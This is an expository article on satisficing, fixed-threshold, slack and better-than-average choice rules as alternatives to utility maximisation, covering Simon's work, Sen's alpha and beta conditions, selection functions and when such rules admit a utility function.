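# Satisficing, threshold and better-than-average choice rules as alternatives to utility maximisation

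## Choosing the best, choosing well enough, and what a utility function represents

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough, even if a better one is available. The agent making the choice can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists, psychologists and philosophers contrast satisficing with utility maximisation, the standard model of choice, in which the agent always picks an option with the highest utility. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, proposed satisficing in the mid-twentieth century as a more realistic account of how people and organisations decide. Other alternatives to maximisation let the agent choose any option that is close to the best available, or any that is at least as good as the average.

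Whether these rules are real alternatives to maximisation depends partly on what "utility" means. If utility is something the agent wants as much of as possible, an agent that settles for good enough does not maximise it. Modern economists often use "utility function" to mean a numerical summary of an agent's choices, and they count any agent whose choices fit such a summary as a maximiser, however it reaches its decisions. An agent that satisfices with respect to one quantity may therefore maximise another.

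### Options, menus and choice rules

An option is something the agent can choose, and X is the set of all options that might ever come up, which we assume is finite. A menu is the set of options available on one occasion, and can be any nonempty subset A of X. Each option yields a payoff, usually a number such as a price or a test score, but sometimes another kind of outcome. The function u: X → R that gives each option its payoff is called the task.

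A choice rule states which options the agent may choose from each menu. Formally it is a function C that takes a menu A to a nonempty set C(A) of options from A. A maximiser of payoff, for instance, has the rule

C(A) = {x ∈ A : u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y ∈ A}.

C(A) can contain several options, and theorists interpret this slightly differently. Dean, in the lecture notes *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, takes a set of two snacks to mean that the person would be happy with either. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, takes the set to contain the options whose selection an outside theorist cannot rule out. The two readings are compatible for a satisficer, because the agent finds several options good enough and some fact outside the rule, such as which option it noticed first, determines which one it takes. As Dean notes, C depends only on the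 contents of the menu, and not on the order of presentation, the time for thought or any reference point.

### When a utility function exists

Suppose now that an observer sees what an agent accepts from every menu but knows nothing of its aims. The observer can describe the agent as a utility maximiser if there is a function v on the options such that, for every menu A,

C(A) = {x ∈ A : v(x) ≥ v(y) for every y ∈ A}.

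The equals sign means that the accepted options must be exactly the options with the highest v. If they only had to be among the highest, a function with the same value everywhere would fit any behaviour. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point this out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* when they define rational choice.

Whether such a v exists depends on two conditions relating what the agent accepts from a menu to what it accepts from a larger one.

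- **Property alpha.** If the agent accepts x from a menu A, it also accepts x from any smaller menu that contains x.
- **Property beta.** If the agent accepts both x and y from a menu B, then from any larger menu that contains B it accepts either both or neither.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences illustrates beta with restaurants. Some friends can walk to three restaurants and find two of them equally suitable. Then they learn that they have a car and can reach two more. Under beta, they may now prefer one of the new places to both old favourites, or keep both favourites as options, but they may not keep one and drop the other. Alpha is the older condition. Tyson traces it to the statistician Herman Chernoff, with a precursor in the work of John Nash. The Greek letters come from the economist Amartya Sen.

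By a classical result, a choice rule on a finite X satisfies alpha and beta if and only if there is a utility function v whose maximisers are exactly the options the rule accepts.

The easy direction is that maximising v implies alpha and beta. If x has the highest v in a menu, it also has the highest v in any subset that contains it, which gives alpha. If x and y both have the highest v in a subset, then v(x) = v(y), so either both have the highest v in the full menu or neither does, which gives beta.

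For the other direction, we define x to be at least as good as y when x ∈ C({x, y}). Since the agent always accepts something, this ranks any two options. To see that the ranking is also transitive, suppose that x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z. If the agent accepts z from the menu {x, y, z}, then z ∈ C({y, z}) by alpha. Since y is also in C({y, z}), the agent accepts y from {x, y, z} by beta. By the same argument, if it accepts y from {x, y, z}, it also accepts x. It must accept at least one of the three, so it accepts x. Then x ∈ C({x, z}) by alpha, so x is at least as good as z.

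The pairwise ranking determines what the agent accepts from every menu. By alpha, anything the agent accepts from A is at least as good as every other option in A. Conversely, suppose x is at least as good as everything in A, and let y be an option the agent accepts from A. By alpha, y is in C({x, y}). Since x is at least as good as y, x is also in C({x, y}), so by beta x is in C(A). To represent the ranking numerically, let v(x) be the number of options in X that x is at least as good as.

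The proof uses choices from all pairs and triples, so it assumes that the agent has a settled choice from every menu. Dean calls such assumptions convenient but undesirable. With infinitely many options, alpha and beta no longer guarantee a utility function, because some rankings of infinite sets cannot be represented by numbers.

### What the function describes

The observer builds v from the agent's choices after they are made, so the argument does not assume that the agent calculates anything. Osborne and Rubinstein say that people do not usually maximise anything consciously; the defence of the model is that they often behave as if they did. The function v also need not measure anything good for the agent. Someone who always picks the most painful option available has a well-behaved utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point to machines, plants and institutions,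 whose preferences an observer can reconstruct from what they do without claiming that those preferences describe any state of mind.

The choices also determine only the order in which v ranks the options, so any function with the same ranking represents the choice rule equally well. In Dean's example, a person who prefers Jaffa cakes to Kit Kats and Kit Kats to crisps could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or 100,000, −1 and −2. An experiment on such choices can therefore test whether the person maximises some utility function, but not whether they value a Kit Kat twice as much as a packet of crisps.

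Whether a choice violates alpha can also depend on how the options are described. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. Offered salmon or steak, he orders salmon. The waiter then tells him that snails and frog's legs are also available, and the diner, who detests both, switches to steak. He chooses steak from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which violates alpha, so no utility function on the four dishes fits his choices. His behaviour still makes sense, because a restaurant that serves snails probably cooks steak well. If the observer lists "good steak" and "poor steak" as separate options, the violation disappears.

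This remedy needs limits, because an observer who may redescribe options at will can turn almost any behaviour into maximisation. For example, a person who always takes the middle option on a left-to-right scale also violates alpha. She picks the third of five political candidates, but picks the fourth when only the last three are available. If the observer redescribes the options by their position in the menu ("the median", "one to the left of the median"), she becomes a maximiser who likes medians best. The claim that an agent maximises utility therefore has content only when we specify what the utility function is a function of.

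### Simon's proposal

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the mid-century work of Paul Samuelson, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shifted economists' attention from how people reason to what they choose, and Simon objected to the classical picture because it abstracted away from that reasoning.

Simon's doubts went back to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. As he recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), two city agencies ran the playgrounds jointly and argued constantly over how to divide money between upkeep and play supervision. His economics textbooks implied that they should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They could not, because nobody could measure how spending affected results, and because one manager saw a playground as a green space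 in a crowded city while the other saw it as a place where adults guided children's play.

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon generalised the complaint, arguing that real decision makers have only fragmentary knowledge of the consequences of their choices, imperfectly anticipate how much they will value those consequences, and think of only a few of the possible courses of action. He later conceded that the book treated bounded rationality, his name for the rationality of agents with such limits, mostly as whatever falls short of omniscience. It lacked a positive account of how a limited agent chooses.

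In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power that organisms actually have. The classical agent must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently, and know which outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, follow from each action. Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs these computations in a choice of any complexity. He admitted that his own account relied on casual observation, and he added two informal trials, one with chess positions and one with students and friends.

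His main simplification was to let payoffs take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. A person selling a house might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and any lower price unsatisfactory. Psychologists already called such a boundary the aspiration level. The agent looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, then for an action whose possible outcomes all lie within that set.

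Simon considered the obvious objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both prices were very satisfactory. He replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next and never gets to choose between the two prices. He added that a two-valued payoff may approximate a finer one well enough if each additional dollar matters less than the last. Neither reply covers a seller who has both offers at once and cares about the difference, but Simon claimed only that the two-valued payoff suits certain kinds of situation.

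Satisficing can save a lot of computation. From the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. Simon looked for any move that led to a clearly won position, without asking which winning move was best. By his rough estimate, this left fewer than 100 lines of play to examine in each of the two positions he tried. Better arithmetic alone could hardly provide a saving of this kind.

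The same device works for goals that share no common scale. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and accept any job that meets them all, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. Formally, an outcome with payoffs V₁, V₂, … on the separate goals is satisfactory when Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i, where kᵢ is the minimum for goal i. There may be no such option, or more than one. Simon suggested that an agent that fails to find one lowers its aspirations or searches more widely, and that an agent with several takes the first it comes across.

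The 1955 paper refers only to "satisfactory" options. Simon introduced the verb "satisfice" in a 1956 sequel about the environments in which organisms choose. He wrote there that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimise. Many writers explain the word as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", but Tyson reports that Simon identified it as Scottish. Simon used the word more broadly in his Nobel lecture, where decision makers can satisfice either by finding a satisfactory solution for a realistic model of the world or by finding the optimal solution for a simplified one. On this usage, an agent can maximise within its model and still satisfice in the world. Simon thought neither approach better in general.

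### One menu, four rules

This example shows how the rules differ. A menu has five options, each named by its payoff: 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0. The average payoff is 6.

| Rule | Lowest payoff that the agent will take | Accepted options |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisation | 10, the best available | {10} |
| Fixed threshold of 4 | 4, the same in every menu | {10, 9, 7, 4} |
| Slack of 1 | 9, one less than the best available | {10, 9} |
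| Better than average | 6, the average of the menu | {10, 9, 7} |

A fixed threshold is a payoff level that is the same for every menu. Slack is how far an option may fall short of the best and still be acceptable. All of these rules except the fixed threshold use a threshold that varies with the menu, and Tyson writes this threshold as a function θ(A).

One menu is not enough to tell the rules apart. An agent with a fixed threshold of 7, an agent with a slack of 3 and an agent that follows the better-than-average rule all accept {10, 9, 7} here. Their choices differ when the menu changes, and alpha and beta constrain how choices vary across menus.

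The rules also differ in how much information they use from the payoffs. If every payoff is squared, the menu becomes 100, 81, 49, 16 and 0, and the order is unchanged. The maximiser chooses as before, and so does the agent with the fixed threshold if the threshold is also squared, from 4 to 16. But the average is now 49.2, so the better-than-average agent rejects the option whose payoff was 7, and an agent that still allows a slack of 1 accepts only the best option. Slack and averages depend on the sizes of the payoffs, while the utility function in the classical result represents only an order. The payoffs u that a rule uses are therefore different from the utility v that an observer recovers from the resulting choices, even when both assign numbers to the same options.

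Three questions remain about any such rule. How can we state it exactly, given that the acceptable set may depend on the whole task, as it does for a selection function? What utility function, if any, has the accepted options as its maximisers? Do people, animals or trained AI systems choose this way, and would it be rational for them to do so?

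## Rules as functions of the whole task

The choice rules in the classical result take a menu and return the options the agent may choose, while each option's payoff stays fixed. We can instead fix the options and let the payoffs vary. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone choosing a flight between two cities. The price list is a task u: X → R, where X is the set of flights and R is the set of possible payoffs. The traveller's rule maps every possible price list to a set of flights they would be willing to book. Payoffs don't have to be single numbers. If the traveller also cares about the number of stops, each payoff is a pair of a price and a number of stops.

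### Selection functions and quantifiers

Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2018), in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, call a rule of this kind a selection function. If P(X) is the set of all subsets of X, a selection function has the form

ψ: (X → R) → P(X).

The expression (X → R) stands for the set of all tasks, so ψ is a higher-order function, meaning that it takes a function as its input. Integration is a familiar example, since it takes a function and returns a number. Maximisation is the selection function argmax, which returns the options with the highest payoff.

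Many other selection functions exist. In one of the paper's examples, a diner always orders the second most expensive wine in the restaurant. X is the set of wines, u(x) is the price of wine x, and ψ(u) contains every wine at the second-highest price. If three wines cost 20, 30 and 40, the diner orders the one at 30. If they cost 20, 20 and 30, he orders either of the wines at 20. The selection function describes only what he orders, which he may do out of habit or for some good reason that the model leaves out.

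We can also describe the diner by the prices he finds acceptable instead of the bottles. A quantifier is a function

q: (X → R) → P(R)

that takes a task and returns a set of acceptable payoffs. The maximiser's quantifier returns the highest payoff, and the diner's returns the second-highest price. The name comes from logic. The phrase "there is an x such that" turns a yes-or-no answer for each x into a single yes or no, so it too is a function of a function.

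Each description can be converted into the other. Given a selection function ψ, we get a quantifier by collecting the payoffs of the accepted options, q(u) = {u(x) : x ∈ ψ(u)}. Given a quantifier q, we get a selection function by collecting the options with acceptable payoffs, ψ(u) = {x ∈ X : u(x) ∈ q(u)}. Both conversions can lose information. A quantifier may contain payoffs that no option yields. If an agent would be content only with a million dollars and no option pays that much, the quantifier still contains that payoff, but the corresponding selection function returns the empty set. A selection function may accept one option and reject another with the same payoff, and no quantifier can express that difference.

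These definitions come from proof theory, the branch of logic that studies mathematical proofs. Researchers found that certain complex proofs correspond to computer programs that calculate equilibria of games. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, credit the approach to Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva. They interpret a selection function as specifying what a player considers rational, and classical game theory as the special case in which every player uses argmax. The earliest versions returned a single payoff or option, but later versions return sets, which suits satisficers.

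### A list of rules

*Game Theory without Argmax Part 1* (Cleo Nardo, 2023), a post for AI safety researchers, collects a range of rules in this form. The main ones are listed below, where u(x) is a real number.

| Rule | The agent accepts x in task u when |
|---|---|
| Maximisation | u(x) ≥ u(y) for every option y |
| Anchor option s | u(x) ≥ u(s) |
| Slack ε | u(x) ≥ max u − ε |
| Fixed threshold α | u(x) ≥ α |
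| Better than average, with reference distribution π | u(x) ≥ the sum of π(y)u(y) over all options y |
| Fixed set S | x is in S, whatever the payoffs |

The anchor option s might be the default, doing nothing, or an option that a human has approved. Someone who would accept any job offer at least as good as their present job uses that job as the anchor. A pay rise in that job then raises the standard that offers must meet. Nardo identifies this rule with Simon's satisficing, but Simon's house seller is closer to the rule with a fixed threshold, because the price that satisfied the seller did not depend on the payoff of any other option.

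Hedges and colleagues formalise satisficing differently. Their agent has an ideal option x₀ and accepts any outcome within a distance r of the outcome of x₀. The distance makes sense when outcomes are points in a space with several dimensions, one for each goal. With a single numerical payoff, however, the agent can reject a payoff for being too high. If x₀ yields 5 and r is 1, the agent accepts payoffs from 4 to 6 and rejects 10. The definition therefore fits satisficing only if no available option is much better than x₀.

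The anchor rule in the table can be extended to several anchors, so that an agent accepts only options at least as good as all of them. Adding anchors moves the rule step by step towards maximisation, which it reaches when every option is an anchor. The single-anchor rule is also a special case of the better-than-average rule, because the average payoff is u(s) when the reference distribution puts all its weight on the anchor s.

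Nardo interprets slack as imprecise measurement, since an agent that measures payoffs only to within ε cannot tell the best option from one slightly worse. The fixed set describes things that do not respond to payoffs, such as a program that defects in every game. The post also includes a rule that accepts the top few per cent of options, similar to the quantilisers that some AI safety researchers have proposed.

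### Four properties

A rule is **total** if it accepts at least one option in every task. With finitely many options, maximisation is total, and so are the slack and better-than-average rules, because the best option always qualifies. The anchor rule is total because the anchor itself qualifies. A fixed threshold is not total, because every payoff may fall below it. The diner's rule is not total either, because there is no second-highest price if all the wines cost the same. When a rule returns the empty set, it does not predict what the agent will do, and any choice the agent makes refutes the model.

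Totality is harder to achieve with infinitely many options. If the payoffs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, no option is best, so a maximiser cannot choose any of them. An agent that tolerates a shortfall of 0.1 from the limit of 1 can choose any option with a payoff of at least 9/10.

One rule is **more selective** than another if, in every task, every option it accepts is also accepted by the other. Maximisation is more selective than the anchor, slack and better-than-average rules, and a slack of 1 is more selective than a slack of 2. Neither the anchor rule nor the better-than-average rule with equal weights is more selective than the other, because the anchor's payoff can be above the average in one task and below it in another. The same is true of maximisation and a fixed threshold, because maximisation accepts the best option even when it falls below the threshold.

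A rule is **consequentialist** if, whenever u(x) = u(y), it accepts both x and y or neither. A quantifier can describe such a rule without loss. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) calls the same property closedness. All the rules in the table have it except the fixed set, which may contain only one of two options with equal payoffs.

Their main example of a rule without this property comes from voting. Three judges choose between contestants A and B by majority. One judge has no favourite and only wants to have voted for the winner. This judge's options are the votes A and B, and the payoff is the winner, so a task states who would win after each vote. If the other two judges disagree, this judge decides the contest and either vote is acceptable. If the other two both vote for A, then A wins whatever this judge does, but only a vote for A is acceptable.

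A consequentialist rule is **context-independent** if its acceptable payoffs depend only on which payoffs the agent can reach. Formally, q(u) = q(u′) whenever Im(u) = Im(u′), where Im(u) is the set of payoffs that at least one option yields. The definition concerns payoffs, so the chosen option can still change. If two options swap payoffs, a maximiser may switch from one to the other, but the highest payoff is still the acceptable one.

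Hedges and colleagues show that an agent that aims for a payoff as close as possible to the average may or may not be context-independent, depending on how it takes the average. Suppose four options pay 0, 5, 10 and 10. The agent is context-independent if it averages the reachable payoffs (0, 5 and 10), which gives 5. It is not context-independent if it averages over the options, which gives 6.25 because 10 counts twice.

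Sometimes the number of options that lead to a payoff matters in its own right. In another of the paper's examples, a driver likes three beaches equally well. One highway leads to the first, two lead to the second and three lead to the third. The highways are the options and the beaches are the payoffs. The driver heads for the third beach to reduce the risk of getting stuck in traffic. If three highways led to the first beach and one led to the third, the driver would choose the first, even though the same beaches would still be reachable.

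### Which rules have a utility function

The classical result recovers a utility function from choices between options with fixed payoffs. When payoffs vary from task to task, we need a function that gives a value to each payoff rather than to each option.

Nardo introduces the definition with a robot that maximises something, perhaps the number of paperclips or happy humans. Nardo prefers to let the payoff be the state of the world that results from an action. The task then describes only what each action would cause, which an observer can learn by studying the robot's surroundings. The rule captures the robot's goals, and the observer can learn it by putting the robot in different surroundings and watching what it does. The observer therefore has to discover whether the robot has a utility function. If the payoff were instead the robot's own utility, every maximiser would follow the same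 rule, argmax, but the observer could not write down the task without already knowing what the robot maximises.

Let v be a function from payoffs to real numbers. Then v is a classical utility function of the rule ψ if

ψ(u) = argmax(v∘u) for every task u,

where v∘u gives each option x the value v(u(x)). For a robot that maximises paperclips, v counts the paperclips in each state of the world. The same v must work for every task.

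This requirement already excludes many rules, because *a rule that is not context-independent has no classical utility function*. To prove this, suppose that ψ does have a classical utility function v. The agent then accepts x exactly when v(u(x)) ≥ v(u(y)) for every option y. As y ranges over the options, u(y) ranges over the reachable payoffs, so this condition is the same as

v(u(x)) ≥ v(r) for every r in Im(u).

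The inequality depends only on the payoff of x and the set Im(u). Two tasks with the same reachable payoffs therefore have the same acceptable payoffs, so ψ is context-independent.

The better-than-average rule with equal weights fails the test. Compare two tasks with four options:

- With payoffs (0, 5, 10, 10), the average is 6.25, so the agent accepts 10 and rejects 5.
- With payoffs (0, 0, 5, 10), the average is 3.75, so the agent accepts both 5 and 10.

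The reachable payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 in both tasks, but the acceptable ones differ. No utility function v fits both tasks, because it would need v(10) > v(5) in the first and v(10) = v(5) in the second.

The anchor rule fails too. If the anchor s yields 0 and two other options yield 5 and 10, the agent accepts all three. If the anchor yields 10 and the other options yield 0 and 5, the agent accepts only the anchor. A payoff of 5 is acceptable in the first task but not in the second, although the reachable payoffs are the same.

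Because the better-than-average rule depends on every option, it also matters how we represent an unavailable one. If we leave the option in X with a payoff of minus infinity, a maximiser will choose as if it were absent. This does not work for the better-than-average rule, as an example in a comment on Nardo's post shows. A professor picks students who score at least the average but ignores Charlie. Alice has 5 points and Bob has 4, so the average is 4.5 and only Alice qualifies. If we represent Charlie's exclusion by giving him 0 points, the average falls to 3 and Bob qualifies as well. Any lower score for Charlie reduces the average further. We have to remove Charlie from the set of options before taking the average.

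### Context-independence is not enough

The diner's rule is context-independent, because the second-highest price depends only on which prices are on the list. But no classical utility function v over prices can represent his choices. When the wines cost 20, 30 and 40, he orders the one at 30 rather than the one at 20, which requires v(30) > v(20). When they cost 20, 20 and 30, he orders one at 20 rather than the one at 30, which requires v(20) > v(30). Specifying what he does when all the prices are equal doesn't remove this contradiction, which comes from other tasks.

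Hedges and colleagues prove that, if there are at least as many options as payoffs, a rule's quantifier is context-independent exactly when we can calculate it by listing the reachable payoffs and then applying a fixed choice rule to that list. The classical result applies to the list as a menu of payoffs, so if R is finite, a total context-independent rule has a classical utility function if and only if its choice rule on payoffs satisfies alpha and beta. The diner violates alpha, because he chooses 30 from {20, 30, 40} but not from the smaller menu {20, 30}.

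Other context-independent rules violate beta. Suppose an agent prefers outcome A to B, cannot compare either with C, and accepts any outcome that is not worse than another reachable one. If only B and C are reachable, it accepts both. If A also becomes reachable, it still accepts C but rejects B. A classical utility function would need v(B) = v(C) in the first case and v(C) > v(B) in the second. Selection functions can describe such an agent without first filling in the missing comparisons, which Nardo and Hedges and colleagues all count as an advantage.

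### Utility functions for other rules

An agent without a classical utility function may still have a utility function relative to another rule. If Φ is a rule for numerical payoffs, Nardo calls v a Φ-utility function of ψ when

ψ(u) = Φ(v∘u) for every task u.

This is the classical definition when Φ is argmax. When Φ is the better-than-average rule, the agent uses v to value each outcome and accepts the options whose value is at least the average.

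Suppose such an agent chooses among three hotels, one poor, one fair and one excellent, and values the poor hotel at 0 and the excellent one at 10. If it values the fair hotel at 4, the average is about 4.7, so it accepts only the excellent hotel. If it values the fair hotel at 6, the average is about 5.3, so it also accepts the fair one. In general, it accepts the fair hotel exactly when it values that hotel at or above the midpoint of the other two values. A maximiser would choose the excellent hotel in every case. The better-than-average agent's choices therefore reveal something about the distances between its values, while a maximiser's choices reveal only their order.

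We can make this precise by asking which changes to the payoffs never alter the agent's choices. Suppose we replace every payoff r with g(r) and keep the rule the same, including any slack or threshold.

| Rule | Changes that never alter the choices | A change that can alter them |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisation | Any strictly increasing g | Reversing the order of the payoffs |
| Anchor option | Any strictly increasing g | Reversing the order of the payoffs |
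| Better than average, equal weights | g(r) = ar + b with a > 0 | Squaring: from 10, 7 and 0 the agent accepts 7, but from 100, 49 and 0 it rejects 49 |
| Slack of 1 | g(r) = r + b | Doubling: from 10 and 9 the agent accepts 9, but from 20 and 18 it rejects 18 |
| Fixed threshold of 5 | Only changes that move no payoff across 5 | Adding 2: the agent rejects 4 but accepts 6 |

Maximisation and the anchor rule differ in whether they have a classical utility function, but both use only the order of the payoffs. Any change to the payoffs that preserves this order therefore preserves the choices.

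For the better-than-average rule, changing the unit or zero point of the payoffs changes their average in the same way, but squaring the payoffs does not, as the earlier menu of five options showed. The entry for this rule assumes at least three options. With two options and equal weights, an option is at least as good as the average exactly when it is at least as good as the other, so the rule is the same as maximisation.

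Slack is a fixed distance, so the agent's choices depend on the unit in which payoffs are measured. Adding a constant to every payoff preserves the choices because it leaves all distances unchanged. If the slack is ε, any strictly increasing function g with g(r + ε) = g(r) + ε for every r also preserves the choices, even if it stretches some short distances and shrinks others. Among changes of the form ar + b with a > 0, only those with a = 1 meet this condition.

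A fixed threshold uses less information than the other rules in one respect, since an agent with a threshold of 5 does not distinguish between 6 and 600. But the threshold has meaning only relative to a scale. If we convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit and leave a threshold of 20 unconverted, the agent may accept rooms close to freezing.

Nardo says that a classical utility function is meaningful only up to changes of the form ar + b with a > 0. That is the usual statement for agents who choose between gambles by expected utility. For argmax alone, a wider range of changes leaves the choice the same, as the table shows. Nardo also correctly says that for an agent with slack or a fixed threshold, even two utility functions that differ only in their unit can lead to different choices.

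### Whether some utility function always fits

One commenter on Nardo's post was not convinced that the extra generality achieves anything. The commenter objected that maximisers of certain utility functions also show most of the behaviours the post describes. If so, we could keep argmax and look for a suitable utility function.

In one sense the objection is correct. Take any total rule ψ and define

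w(x, u) = 1 if x ∈ ψ(u), and w(x, u) = 0 otherwise.

In each task, the options with the highest w are exactly the ones that ψ accepts, so the agent maximises w. Hedges and colleagues themselves use this construction to translate games between players with arbitrary total selection functions into ordinary games with numerical payoffs.

The earlier proof still stands, because w is not a classical utility function. A classical utility function gives each payoff the same value in every task, while w may give the same option with the same payoff a value of 1 in one task and 0 in another. As a result, every total rule maximises its own w, even a rule that takes the worst option whenever the payoffs add up to an even number and the best option otherwise. So we learn nothing about an agent with a total rule from the claim that it maximises w. We also cannot use w to predict the agent's next choice,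 because we cannot calculate w for a new task until we know which options the agent would accept there.

A more modest way to extend utility is to let it depend on the option as well as its payoff, but not on the payoffs of the other options, so that the agent maximises some w(x, u(x)). This is often reasonable. The judge who wants to vote for the winner gets a utility of 1 if the vote matches the winner and 0 otherwise, and this function works in every task. Hedges and colleagues discuss an honest agent who wants as much money as possible but refuses to break the law. If at least one legal option is available, giving every illegal option a very low utility reproduces the agent's choices. In both cases, including the option adds something the agent plausibly cares about, like the quality of the steak in Luce and Raiffa's restaurant.

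Even this extension cannot turn the anchor rule into maximisation. Suppose option a yields 3 and option b yields 7. If the anchor yields 0, the agent accepts both, so w(a, 3) = w(b, 7). If the anchor yields 5, the agent accepts b and rejects a, so w(a, 3) < w(b, 7). No function of the option and its own payoff can satisfy both conditions. A similar problem arises for the better-than-average rule. With payoffs (0, 5, 10, 10), the agent accepts the third option and rejects the second, but if the fourth option yields 0 instead of 10, it accepts both the second and the third. We can treat these agents as maximisers only if we let the utility of one option depend on the payoffs of others.

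A defender of utility maximisation could accept this and say that such agents care about how an option compares with the alternatives. Some people do, and the longer description may be accurate for them, but the formal construction is no evidence of it. The economist Amartya Sen, whom Hedges and colleagues quote, said of similar cases that an "as if" preference is "a devised construction" that may have no plausibility as something the person wants. Someone who follows a moral rule can end up with an outcome that they do not desire in any ordinary sense, so a utility function that reproduces their choice gives a misleading account of why they made it.

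Representing the judges' goals by numbers is also laborious. In *Higher-Order Game Theory*, Hedges and colleagues point out that the analyst must first work out who wins under each combination of votes, then check which judges voted for the winner, and only then assign the ones and zeros. This takes a few minutes with three judges, but with twenty judges who have various goals it is slow and error-prone, and a reader of the finished table would struggle to recover what each judge wanted. A selection function that describes a judge stays the same when the number of judges or the voting system changes.

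The commenter added that maximisers can reproduce even more of these behaviours if we allow for limits on their information. This part of the objection is stronger. A shopper who stops at the first adequate coat may be maximising the coat's value minus the cost of further searching. That explanation needs no utility function that changes with the task. It also implies that the shopper will search for longer when the cost of searching falls, which an experimenter can test.

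## Fixed thresholds, and when a satisficer is a maximiser in another form

An agent with a fixed threshold θ accepts every option with a payoff of at least θ. The philosophy paper *Satisficing and substantive values* calls this absolute-level satisficing and contrasts it with accepting anything reasonably close to the best available. We take θ as given for now. Whether such an agent has a classical utility function also depends on what it does when every option falls below θ.

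### When nothing is good enough

Suppose a traveller wants a hotel with a guest rating of at least 7. From hotels rated 9, 8 and 4, the traveller accepts the first two. If the only hotels are rated 6 and 4, the traveller might accept either, take the better one, or refuse both.

| With hotels rated 6 and 4, the traveller accepts | Utility v(r) of a payoff r |
|---|---|
| Either hotel | 1 if r ≥ θ, otherwise 0 |
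| Only the hotel rated 6 | min(r, θ), the smaller of r and θ |
| Neither hotel | No utility function exists |

A traveller who would accept any hotel that reaches 7 maximises a utility that is 1 for those hotels and 0 for the rest. If at least one hotel reaches 7, only the hotels that do have the highest utility. If none does, all the hotels tie at 0. Simon gave these same two values to satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes.

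A traveller who accepts any hotel rated 7 or higher, and otherwise takes the best available, maximises a utility equal to the hotel's rating capped at 7. Hotels rated 9, 8 and 4 have utilities of 7, 7 and 4, so the first two tie. If the only hotels are rated 6 and 4, the cap has no effect and the traveller chooses the one rated 6.

No utility function fits the traveller who refuses both hotels, because at least one of any finite set of options has the highest utility, and a maximiser would accept it. The traveller's choices do satisfy alpha and beta, because whether a hotel qualifies does not depend on which other hotels are available. But the classical result also assumes that the agent accepts at least one option from every menu, and the refusals violate only this assumption. Tyson calls it decisiveness and considers it unobjectionable enough to include in the definition of a choice function.

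The assumption matters more when the agent can walk away. Simon's house seller can reject every offer and keep the house, so the seller seems not to be a maximiser when the menu lists only the offers. If we add "keep the house" to every menu, the seller always chooses something and maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to a satisfactory price, 1/2 to keeping the house and 0 to an unsatisfactory price.

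A choice rule can reasonably select the empty set. Bouyssou and Marchant (2011), in *Subjective expected utility without preferences*, describe a banker who has no immediate budget constraint and approves every credit application that meets the bank's standards. The banker judges each application separately and may approve all of them or none. The banker takes every acceptable application, whereas the traveller takes only one of the acceptable hotels.

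Another fallback is to lower the threshold, as Simon suggested. If the agent always lowers it through the same levels, say from 7 to 5 to 3, and accepts anything when no payoff reaches 3, it maximises the number of these levels that its payoff reaches. More generally, the agent has a utility function v whenever its fallback maximises some bounded function w of the payoffs below θ. This v equals w below θ and gives all payoffs from θ upwards a single value above every value of w. But if the agent falls back on the better-than-average rule, it has no classical utility function, because that rule has none.

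So a satisficer with a fixed threshold can be a maximiser in a substantial sense, because v is the same in every task, unlike the function we can construct for any total rule. An observer who has found θ and the fallback can therefore predict what the agent will accept from a new menu. But v need not express everything the agent wants. It gives two satisfactory prices the same value, even though Simon's seller may prefer the higher one.

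### Three ways to satisfice under risk

A gamble is an option that can yield several payoffs, each with a known probability. A gamble may or may not reach θ, so we need to decide how the threshold applies to it. Writing X for the uncertain payoff, we can distinguish three rules:

- **Expected-payoff threshold.** Accept any gamble whose expected payoff is at least θ.
- **Chance of success.** Choose a gamble with the highest probability that X ≥ θ.
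- **Capped payoff.** Choose a gamble with the highest expected value of min(X, θ), so that any payoff above θ counts only as θ.

Let θ be 10. Gamble G pays 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, H pays 9 for certain, and K pays 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Expected payoff | Chance of at least 10 | Expected payoff, capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 12 | 0.4 | 4 |
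| H | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| K | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |

If only G and H are available, only G meets the expected-payoff threshold of 10, since its expected payoff is 12 and H's is 9. An agent that maximises its chance of success also takes G, because H is certain to fail. An agent with capped payoffs takes H, because it gives no credit for the 20 units by which G may exceed the threshold and counts missing the threshold by 1 as only a small loss. When K is also available, an agent using the expected-payoff threshold takes G, one maximising its chance of success takes K, and one with capped payoffs takes H.

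Simon's own rule of 1955 accepts none of them, because it requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory. Byron points out in *Satisficing and Maximizing* that this frees the agent from considering probabilities. He imagines a bettor who would be satisfied with winning more than $100, and also with losing a $10 stake, since there would at least have been a chance to win. Under Simon's rule, this bettor should back a long shot that pays $250, however unlikely the horse is to win, because both outcomes are satisfactory.

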